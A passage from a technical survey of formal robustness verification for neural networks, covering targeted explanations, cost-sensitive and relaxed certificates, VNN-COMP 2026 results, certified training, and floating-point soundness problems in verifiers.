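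| Measure | ViTaX, MNIST | VeriX, MNIST | ViTaX, GTSRB | VeriX, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Features in the explanation | 121 | 472 | 31 | 765 |
| Stability | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per image | 11.89 | 699.91 | 47.23 | 1,536.34 |

These numbers show that ViTaX quickly finds a small set of pixels that matter for a chosen pair of classes. They don't show that it is better than VeriX at VeriX's own task, because the two systems prove different things. VeriX holds the features in its explanation fixed, while ViTaX lets them vary. On MNIST, VeriX left about 312 of the 784 pixels free and ruled out all nine wrong classes, while ViTaX freed 121 pixels and ruled out one wrong class. VeriX frees the least sensitive pixels first and ViTaX the most sensitive, so neither guarantee implies the other, and comparing the two feature counts is nearly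 meaningless.

Fidelity favours ViTaX by construction because it rewards movement towards a target that VeriX is not given. A method can also score high without a proof. A gradient search with no guarantee scored 0.52 on MNIST in a hundredth of a second per image, but only 0.10 on the traffic signs.

The difference in speed comes from the number of solver calls. VeriX has to test every pixel with a separate call, so its 699.91 seconds works out to about 0.9 seconds per call. ViTaX made only about ten calls, at about 1.2 seconds each, because it stops at the first failure in its ranking. Measuring the time saved by targeting alone would require running the same prefix search with the same solver, once against one class and once against all of them.

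The original VeriX was also an old baseline by 2026. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents its successor, VeriX+, which tries to free half of the remaining features in one call and splits the group only if the proof fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) found that this was faster than testing features one by one on every benchmark, and by almost a third on one MNIST network. It then saved more time by reusing branch-and-bound results from earlier calls. *FAME* (2026) describes a version of the group search that works with different solvers.

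### What a ViTaX result guarantees

Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee as "the classification y persists and remains distinguishable from t", but their condition guarantees only the second half. In the example network, let only x2 vary, with ε = 0.6 and C as the target. A's logit never falls below 2.0 and C's never exceeds 1.6, so the set {x2} satisfies the definition. But the network predicts B at (1, −0.1), which differs from the original input only in x2. Similarly, for one of their own traffic signs, a "50" sign with "end of 80 limit" as the target, the solver reported that the selected features were not robust against "60". Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method and suggest certifying several targets jointly as a next step.

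The condition also compares the ranges of the two logits, so it can fail where a bound on the margin succeeds. In the example network at ε = 0.3, with C as the target, the gradient of C's logit is 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, so ViTaX frees x1 first. A's logit can then fall to 1.4 and C's can rise to 1.75, so the condition fails even with an exact solver, and ViTaX returns an empty set.

Here the decision is not fragile, since A's margin over C is at least 0.4 even if both inputs vary. Yet the set is empty, which Wang and colleagues write can only happen when the decision is fragile. Bounding the margin directly would fix this without changing the rest of the search. The ranking could also use the margin. C's logit responds three times as strongly to x1 as to x2, but A's margin over C responds equally to both because A's logit also rises with x1.

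Looser bounds produce smaller feature sets, which Wang and colleagues score as better because they are more focused explanations. On a smaller MNIST network, exact stars returned 129.7 features on average in 31 seconds, approximate stars 111.5 in 2 seconds, and the most relaxed stars 109.9. But a smaller set gives a weaker guarantee, because it permits fewer features to change. If a network were completely stable against the target class, ViTaX would return every pixel and get the worst possible score.

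A looser verifier proves less in both ViTaX and VeriX, but it improves ViTaX's count and makes VeriX's worse. When Wu and colleagues replaced a complete verifier with DeepPoly, VeriX's average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, because every feature that DeepPoly could not prove harmless stayed in the explanation.

ViTaX has an optional extra condition, which requires the target's highest logit to exceed the highest logit of every other wrong class. This is meant to ensure that the target is the most prominent alternative. But freeing more features raises the highest logits of all the wrong classes, at different rates, so the combined condition can fail for a short prefix and hold for a longer one. In the example network at ε = 0.16 with B as the target:

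- With only x1 free, B reaches 1.32 and C reaches 1.54, so the extra condition fails.
- With both inputs free, A is at least 1.68, B reaches 1.64 and C reaches 1.62, so both conditions hold.

Bisection tests one feature first. That test fails, so the search discards all longer prefixes and returns nothing. Wang and colleagues leave the extra condition out of their experiments, so the problem does not affect those results. But their proof that the search finds the longest valid prefix includes the condition, and with it the claim is false.

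The proof also assumes a complete solver, and approximate stars don't provide one. This matters less, because the returned set still satisfies the condition, though a larger one may exist. For residual networks with up to 694,000 parameters, Wang and colleagues switched to probabilistic star sets, which give a different kind of guarantee.

### A cost for every pair of classes

Checking a single target class is often not enough, because a stop sign has several dangerous misreadings and a "60" sign has others. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) use a cost matrix with one entry for each pair of original class and wrong class. A zero means that the error doesn't matter. An input is certified cost-sensitive robust if the verifier excludes every wrong class with a nonzero cost. When the costs are unequal, they add up the costs of the classes that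 the verifier could not exclude for each input, then average these totals over the inputs to get the "robust cost".

They also train networks for this purpose. If Jk is the verifier's lower bound on the margin over wrong class k and Ck is the cost of that error, the training loss includes the penalty

log(1 + sum of Ck·exp(−Jk) over the wrong classes k)

The penalty is large when a class with a high cost has a low or negative bound, and classes with zero cost add nothing to it. Zhang and Evans argue that training against every class uses much of a network's capacity to prevent misclassifications that hardly matter.

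The table shows the share of relevant MNIST test images that could not be certified at ε = 0.2, for a network trained against all classes and for networks trained against only the listed errors.

| Errors that matter | Trained against all | Trained against these |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
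| Any even digit read as another digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |

The gain shrinks as the list of errors grows, which fits the argument about capacity. Ordinary classification error stayed close to the original 3.39%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255, the share of cat images that the verifier could not certify against being misclassified as planes fell from 9.3% to 2.6%. These networks were small, and Zhang and Evans described a large gap between them and realistic models.

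Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, reached larger networks by giving up set propagation. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If the original class wins a share pA of the noisy copies and a rival wins pB, the rival cannot take over within a Euclidean distance of

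(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since the shares come from sampling, the certificate holds only with high probability, and it applies to the smoothed classifier.

Under the formula, naming a target can increase the radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the shares are 80% for the original class, 15% for a harmless runner-up, and 4% and 1% for two dangerous classes. The all-class radius is 0.47, the radius against both dangerous classes is 0.65, and the radius against the rarer one alone is 0.79. Xin and colleagues prove that the radii always come in this order. In this example, the radius against both dangerous classes is larger than the all-class radius only because the runner-up is harmless.

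Their training method certified 92.4% of the relevant CIFAR-10 images against one chosen error at a distance of 0.5. Methods that treat all errors as equally serious certified at most 58.0%, with similar overall accuracy. At a distance of 0.25, their method certified only slightly more images than Zhang and Evans's method (93.5% versus 92.4%), but it had higher overall accuracy (80.9% versus 61.2%).

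Xin and colleagues also tried a medical task, sorting images of skin lesions into benign and malignant, where they weighted a missed malignancy ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Their method reached 34.4% certified cost-sensitive robustness, compared with 21.1% for the best method that ignored the weighting. With two classes, each image has only one wrong class, so a targeted certificate and an all-class certificate are the same, and the weighting can help only by shifting the training towards malignant images. The resulting classifier still recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, and a robustness certificate is no use for those it misclassified.

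### Groups of acceptable answers

Some misclassifications are hardly errors. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, give the examples of a leopard mistaken for a jaguar and of images that contain two kinds of subject, where the choice of label is arbitrary. Top-k accuracy allows for such cases by accepting an answer if the correct label has one of the k highest logits. The obvious counterpart for certificates is top-k robustness, which requires the set of the k highest classes to stay the same throughout the region.

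Leino and Fredrikson point out that top-k robustness does not relax the ordinary property. In the example network, the top class stays A for every ε below 0.5. The top two classes at the original input are A and C, but B can overtake C once ε exceeds 0.15. At ε = 0.3, the network is therefore top-1 robust but not top-2 robust.

Their relaxed top-K robustness requires only that the set of k highest-scoring classes stays the same for some k up to K, so it holds whenever ordinary robustness does. Their formula, read literally, lets k differ from one changed input to the next, but their method proves the stronger version, in which one k works for the whole region. Affinity robustness adds a list of acceptable groups and requires the stable set to lie inside one of them. A user could put highways and pastures in one group for satellite images, or use the 20 superclasses that group CIFAR-100's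 100 classes.

To certify a set of k classes, Leino and Fredrikson use a Lipschitz constant Lji for the difference between each pair of logits. The set is stable within ε if, for every class j inside it and every class i outside it,

logit of j > logit of i + ε·Lji

They build this test into the network, which abstains when no permitted set passes it. Certification then takes little more than one forward pass. They report that on ACAS Xu, a single pass certified regions where their networks cannot give particular wrong advice, while formal methods had needed hours on smaller networks. These results aren't directly comparable, because they trained their networks to be certifiable in this way.

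An affinity certificate can fail even when the network predicts only classes the user accepts. Suppose a user of the example network accepts confusion between A and B, but not between either of them and C. At ε = 0.6, the network predicts only A or B, which is acceptable to this user. The certificate still fails because the top class is not stable and the top two classes at the original input, A and C, don't form an acceptable group. The definition depends on how the classes rank at the original input, even when the user doesn't care about the ranking below first place.

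### Targets for a whole network

All these guarantees concern one input at a time. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, extend the targeted question to every possible input. No useful classifier is stable everywhere, because some inputs lie right beside a boundary, so they consider only inputs that the network classifies with some minimum confidence δ. Confidence here means the logit of the predicted class minus the next-highest logit. A network is targeted globally robust for classes c and t if

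every input that it assigns to c with confidence at least δ still gets a class other than t after any permitted change

"Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness" defines a property that can forbid some misclassifications and allow others. For instance, a perturbation may change the prediction from dog to cat, but not from dog to truck. Only the class predicted after the perturbation counts. The paper's verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest δ such that no perturbation causes a forbidden misclassification when the original class's score leads every other class's by more than δ.

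When each input to the example network can change by up to 0.1, that threshold is 0.2 for A becoming B and 0.1 for A becoming C, because those are the most that A's margins over B and C can fall. Some inputs reach both limits. A guarantee covering all classes needs the higher threshold, 0.2.

VHAGaR writes the search as a mixed-integer program in which the original input is also unknown. It speeds up the search by finding dependencies between neurons in two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input, and by running attacks that supply good starting bounds. One MNIST experiment tested when a black square of 3 × 3 pixels in the middle of the image could make the network classify a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours, while the general solver Marabou left a gap of 86.6 between its lower and upper bounds. Across the experiments, the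 average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. The guarantee covers every image, including meaningless noise, so the threshold may be higher than real pictures require.

### The case for covering every class

A targeted certificate fits best when the original class calls for no particular action and one wrong class would trigger a harmful action. The stop sign is therefore a less convincing example than it first appears. Reading it as "60 kph" may be worse than reading it as "no passing", but much of the harm comes from the car failing to recognise that it must stop, which happens in both cases.

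A list of dangerous classes can also be incomplete. Whoever writes it must foresee how other software will use each answer, and the list may become wrong when that software changes. An attacker can aim for any class that the certificate leaves out. In the example at ε = 0.6, leaving out B hides a real counterexample rather than avoiding a hard proof.

Checking fewer wrong classes doesn't always save much computing time, because the easy classes add little to the work. Targeting saves more time when it leaves out a margin that is hard to verify, which tends to belong to a class that the network is likely to confuse with the original.

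However, requiring stability against every class can be unreasonable when the labels overlap. A network with separate classes for similar animals will have images near the boundary between them, and a certificate that rejects all those images is useless for them. Leino and Fredrikson's groups suggest a safer way to write the exceptions: list the acceptable confusions and require proofs against everything else. If a harmless class is missing from that list, the verifier may fail to prove something nobody needed. If the list instead names the classes to prove against, omitting a dangerous one produces a certificate that looks complete but doesn't cover that class.

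A verifier that bounds each margin separately can also report a result for every wrong class and let the user decide which ones matter. For the example network at ε = 0.6, it would report that C cannot overtake A but B can, with (1, −0.1) as proof.

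## Which networks can be certified today?

Whether a verifier can prove such properties depends on the network, how many inputs may change and by how much. The widest comparison is the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run every entrant's tool on the same problems. In 2026, the winner settled 94% of the problems in the main track. These included a network with 138 million parameters and tiny networks on which most tools failed, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a tool can certify a network.

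### The 2026 competition

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues, the organisers, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 regular-track instances, which are grouped into 24 benchmarks. All tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team could choose one with a GPU or one with more processor cores. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to about 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

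A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unsolved instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, for a maximum total of 2,400. Without rescaling, the sentence classifiers alone would determine much of the ranking, because they account for 1,080 of the instances.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Instances solved |
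|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets, branch and bound | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logic-solver search combined with abstraction | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
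| 7 | Bright | Linear bound propagation, branch and bound | 1000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Linear bound propagation without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | Abstract interpretation, branch and bound | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | Intervals, splitting of inputs | 0 | 254 |

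The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines most of the techniques from earlier sections with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. It lost no points for wrong answers and finished within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which was developed over years of published research.

The ranking does not isolate the effect of the set representation, because the tools also differ in how they split problems, how well they use a GPU and how many benchmarks they can handle. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the representation made almost no difference. PyRAT, with zonotopes, solved all 186 instances, CORA solved 184, and the star-set tools nnenum and NNV solved 183 and 177. The gaps were much wider on image classifiers for CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances,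 PyRAT 119 and NNV 105, while CORA entered but solved none. PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, so the representation cannot explain the difference between them.

Some of the solved instances are not strict certificates. NNV and n2v include a sampling method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the published totals do not separate its results from proofs. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search finds no violation, an approach its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

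Tools that, like the winner, use linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU also performed best in 2025. Total scores cannot be compared between the two years because they depend on each year's benchmarks and competitors. The ACAS Xu networks allow a comparison over a longer period. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

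### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The table shows the winner's results on nine of the benchmarks. The number of varying inputs is often much smaller than one would expect from the size of the network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
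| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
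| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The image generators produce a picture of a road from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the car ahead. A second network then estimates this distance from the picture, and the property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A verifier can split five input ranges into small pieces regardless of how many neurons the networks have, but this is impractical for an image classifier with 3,072 varying inputs.

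α,β-CROWN solved every instance of the VGG-16 benchmark, even though VGG-16 looks like the hardest case. The instances range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. When only one pixel varies, most of the network's early neurons do not change, so the problem is far smaller than the size of the network suggests.

The drone controller must be verified over a whole ring-shaped region of states rather than a small neighbourhood of one input, so a verifier may have to examine millions of pieces. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 80 properties, and they solved all 80. The next best tool found nine counterexamples and proved no properties.

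The type of layer matters too. In the binarised traffic-sign networks, most weights are −1 or 1, and activations pass through a function that keeps only their sign. No tool proved any property of these networks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers had already replaced one kind of normalisation with another that is easier to bound. Even so, with each pixel value allowed to change by 1/255, they account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve.

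ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, which would make it far better than the winner on this benchmark, but on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties to the winner's 127. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed every image for which a strong attack found one. The competition therefore could not properly test ACT's transformer results, and 123 is the safer figure for how many of the 200 instances tools can prove.

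Successful proofs may cover very small changes. In a benchmark on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties of networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The properties cover camera movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

### What a simple verifier can solve

SuperSimple measures how many instances need advanced methods. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It never splits a problem, and it ran without a GPU.

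SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. Refuting properties was much easier than proving them. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many as the winner. More than half of the instances it solved involved sentence classifiers. On the other benchmarks, it solved 32% of the instances.

On some benchmarks, sophisticated tools now solve few more instances than SuperSimple, a simple tool. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances with malware classifiers, and 147 of 180 in a benchmark of digit, house-number and CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the winner solved 152. But it completed only 54 of the 139 proofs on ACAS Xu, and none on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

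Those last two results are partly due to the selection of images, which leaves out every image that plain CROWN can verify. The winner settled 80% of the selected CIFAR-100 images and would therefore settle a higher share of ordinary test images. The tools' own developers also supplied the settings for all these results, so a less experienced user may get fewer proofs from the same software.

### Bounds for millions of neurons

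Computing bounds for a very large network can take too much time or memory even before any splitting. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* with Scepter, a system that prepares a separate program for each network architecture.

When a verifier substitutes linear bounds backwards, most of the coefficients are zero, and the architecture determines where nonzero ones can occur. For example, if each neuron in two successive convolutional layers reads three neighbouring values, each final output depends on five neighbouring inputs, whatever the weights are. A general program recomputes these patterns between the numerical steps of every run, which often leaves the GPU waiting. Scepter computes them once and can reuse the resulting program for new weights and new input regions, including the many pieces that splitting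 creates. This makes the analysis faster, but in exact arithmetic the bounds stay the same.

Scepter's implementation of DeepPoly finished analysing a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing implementation finished was a ResNet34 with 968,000. The table shows the time per image on one data-centre GPU.

| Network | Neurons | Intervals | Zonotopes (DeepZ) | DeepPoly |
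|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.0005 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,080 | 0.08 s | 21 s | 8 s |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 967,680 | 0.12 s | Not completed | 45 s |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 2,940,928 | 0.13 s | Not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13,555,712 | 2.4 s | Not completed | 909 s |

On networks that both systems in a comparison completed, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times faster on average than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, and 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly, another GPU implementation. The speedup over auto_LiRPA fell from 8.5 times on small networks to about 2 times on large ones, where arithmetic takes most of the time.

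Scepter's scaling results measure running time, memory and which analyses finished. They do not establish a certified accuracy for either of the two largest networks, although Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both". An analysis can finish and return bounds that are too loose to prove anything.

The input regions were also extremely small. Each pixel could change by up to 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004. Even a successful proof would therefore not cover any other image that such a file could store.

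In the same experiments, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16, although it solved all 18 VGG-16 instances in the competition. The tests differ in their input regions, time limits and hardware. The most likely explanation is that some competition instances vary only a few pixels, while Scepter's test varied all of them.

The clearest evidence that the extra speed leads to proofs comes from a much smaller network, the drone controller. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds from Scepter and from auto_LiRPA. Within 25 seconds per property, the auto_LiRPA version solved 12 of the 80 instances and the Scepter version solved all 80. In the competition, the same benchmark contained 12 false properties and 68 true ones, so all 68 proofs required the faster program. Scepter typically processed more than six million input pieces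 per second.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. One competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes use of this. It rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the outputs stay the same. In the example network at ε = 0.3, r1 is stable and equals x1 + x2. One could replace it with

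ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2) + 1.5

which always has the same value there. But both new ReLUs are unstable, and each adds an error to the zonotope. The lower bound on the margin of A over B falls from 0.35 to 0.05, although the true minimum is still 0.4.

Certified training tries to choose weights for which the bounds are tight. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Adversarial training measures the loss on attacked inputs. This makes networks resist attacks, but Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) point out in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that the networks remain hard to verify because their enclosures are large.

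Gowal and colleagues' interval training computes the loss from the worst outputs that interval bounds allow. Reducing this loss improves the network's real worst case and tightens the bounds. The method takes little extra computation.

The drawback is that the network also pays for errors that exist only in the bounds. In the example at ε = 0.3, take log(1 + exp(−margin)) as the loss for A against B:

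| Training method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, at the original input | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 0.4, at the worst input | 0.51 |
| Interval | −0.2, from interval bounds | 0.80 |

The network already predicts A throughout the region, but the interval loss counts the example as an error. Training then changes weights that did not need to change. Over many examples, this pushes the network towards simpler functions that intervals can bound tightly, and its ordinary accuracy falls.

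Several training methods try to reduce the approximation errors that come from interval bounds. DiffAI (2018) computes the worst case with zonotopes instead of boxes. SABR (2023) keeps intervals but starts from a smaller box inside the input region, so the errors grow less. Since that smaller box does not cover the full region, the trained network needs a separate proof, usually by branch and bound.

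MTL-IBP, one of the methods in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, takes a weighted average of the adversarial and interval losses. The true worst-case loss is at least the adversarial loss and at most the interval loss. In the example, a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss gives a combined loss of 0.54, close to the adversarial loss of 0.51. Increasing this weight makes the network easier to verify but reduces its ordinary accuracy.

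In set-based training, Koller and colleagues compute a gradient for every output in the zonotope, whereas the other methods reduce the enclosure to one worst-case output and adjust the weights using the gradient there. One part of the loss depends on the enclosure's position and improves accuracy, while the other depends on its size and pulls the possible outputs towards the centre. The aim is a network that a fast zonotope analysis can certify without splitting. Koller and colleagues report performance competitive with other robust training methods.

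The 180-instance benchmark of digit, house-number and CIFAR-10 classifiers uses networks from this work, trained with ordinary, interval or set-based methods. The best tools proved 25 properties and refuted 127. Most of the properties were therefore false, so the verifiers were not the main obstacle to certification. The totals combine the three training methods, so they do not show which one helped most.

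### How accurate are certified networks?

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six image classifiers for a new competition benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. All six are variants of CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and three have wider layers. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out, which is an upper limit on what a perfect verifier could certify.

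| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
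| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The best ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained for ε = 2/255 are more than ten percentage points less accurate, and those trained for 8/255 are nearly forty points less accurate. At the larger radius, the network is right and provably stable on only about a third of the images. Both radii are small to a human eye, since 8/255 is a change of about 3% of the brightness range.

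At 8/255, fewer than 1.5% of the images are undecided, so better verifiers would barely help and the network itself must improve. At 2/255, the verifier does limit what can be certified. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the upper limit on its robust accuracy is two points higher. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but α,β-CROWN could not determine this within the time allowed.

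Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out without a verdict. Done one after another, these runs would take about 35 days. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this research, since better training is of limited use if establishing the resulting guarantees takes too much computing.

The competition benchmark contains 60 instances, ten images for each of the six networks, chosen to include many slow cases. α,β-CROWN had already failed to prove or refute 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 27 properties and refuted 11. Vibecheck solved 33 instances in total, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved no properties.

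## When can a certificate be wrong or mean less than it seems?

A verdict of "proved" is reliable only if the verifier's rules are sound, its code has no relevant bugs, and rounding errors do not affect the result. Even then, the proof covers only the network and the region the user described.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs in the earlier sections use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits in 32-bit format and sixteen in 64-bit format. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the network they run is a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

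For the example network at ε = 0.499999999, the smallest margin of A over B is 1 − 2ε, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a proof that the prediction stays A is correct in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, A and B tie at the point (1, 10⁻⁹), which is in the region. There, 1 + 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹ both round to 1, so r1 and r2 are both 1 and both logits are 2.

Rounding can also make a program overestimate a certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched just inside certified radii for inputs with a different prediction. They found one in more than 50% of trials on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST and up to 15% on a neural network for MNIST. In theory, all these rates should be zero. Unlike earlier attacks of this kind, theirs did not need specially built models or inputs.

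These rates include inputs that appear to be inside the radius only because the computer also rounded their distance. When Jin and colleagues required the true distance to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero. The search also targets radii that almost touch the decision boundary. Most certificates for large networks are loose, so small errors are less likely to make them wrong.

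Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the number of features and operations. The errors in these experiments ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks succeeded even when the radius was reduced by 0.1. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, in which the computer rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always lies between them. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, although they chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition.

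Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's rounding errors, but the deployed network has rounding errors too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these depend on the precision and order of the operations. Suppose a neuron adds 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, whose exact sum is 1. Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. Adding the numbers in that order gives 0, but adding 10⁸ and −10⁸ first gives 1.

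Such a neuron can make a network's prediction differ from the one a verifier certifies. Suppose its output is t, and 3·(1 − t) is added to logit B of the example network. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so this changes nothing. On a machine that computes t as 0, the logits at (1, 0.5) are A = 2 and B = 4, so the network predicts B. A verifier that adds the numbers in the other order computes the interval [1, 1] for t, even with outward rounding, and certifies A. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

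To prevent this, the verifier has to enclose everything the deployed program might compute. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, but a standard error bound covers them all. For n numbers, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. This bound is quick to compute but can be very loose. For the neuron above, it allows an error of about 24. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed computation are significantly harder to compute than those for the exact one. Fixing the hardware, precision and order of operations makes the task easier, but the certificate then covers only that set-up.

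### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Verifiers are complicated programs, and ordinary bugs can also make their results wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
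| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues' totals include both proofs that another tool refuted and reported counterexamples that were missing or invalid, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The numbers fit this explanation, since Agate had 661 incorrect results on the sentence classifiers and the winner found 662 counterexamples there. Agate was probably right that most of those properties were false, but the counterexamples it submitted were invalid. The totals do not show how many of NeuralSAT's and nnenum's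 errors were false proofs.

Without the penalties for its 94 incorrect results, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

Some false proofs go uncounted because no other tool refutes them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The results were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

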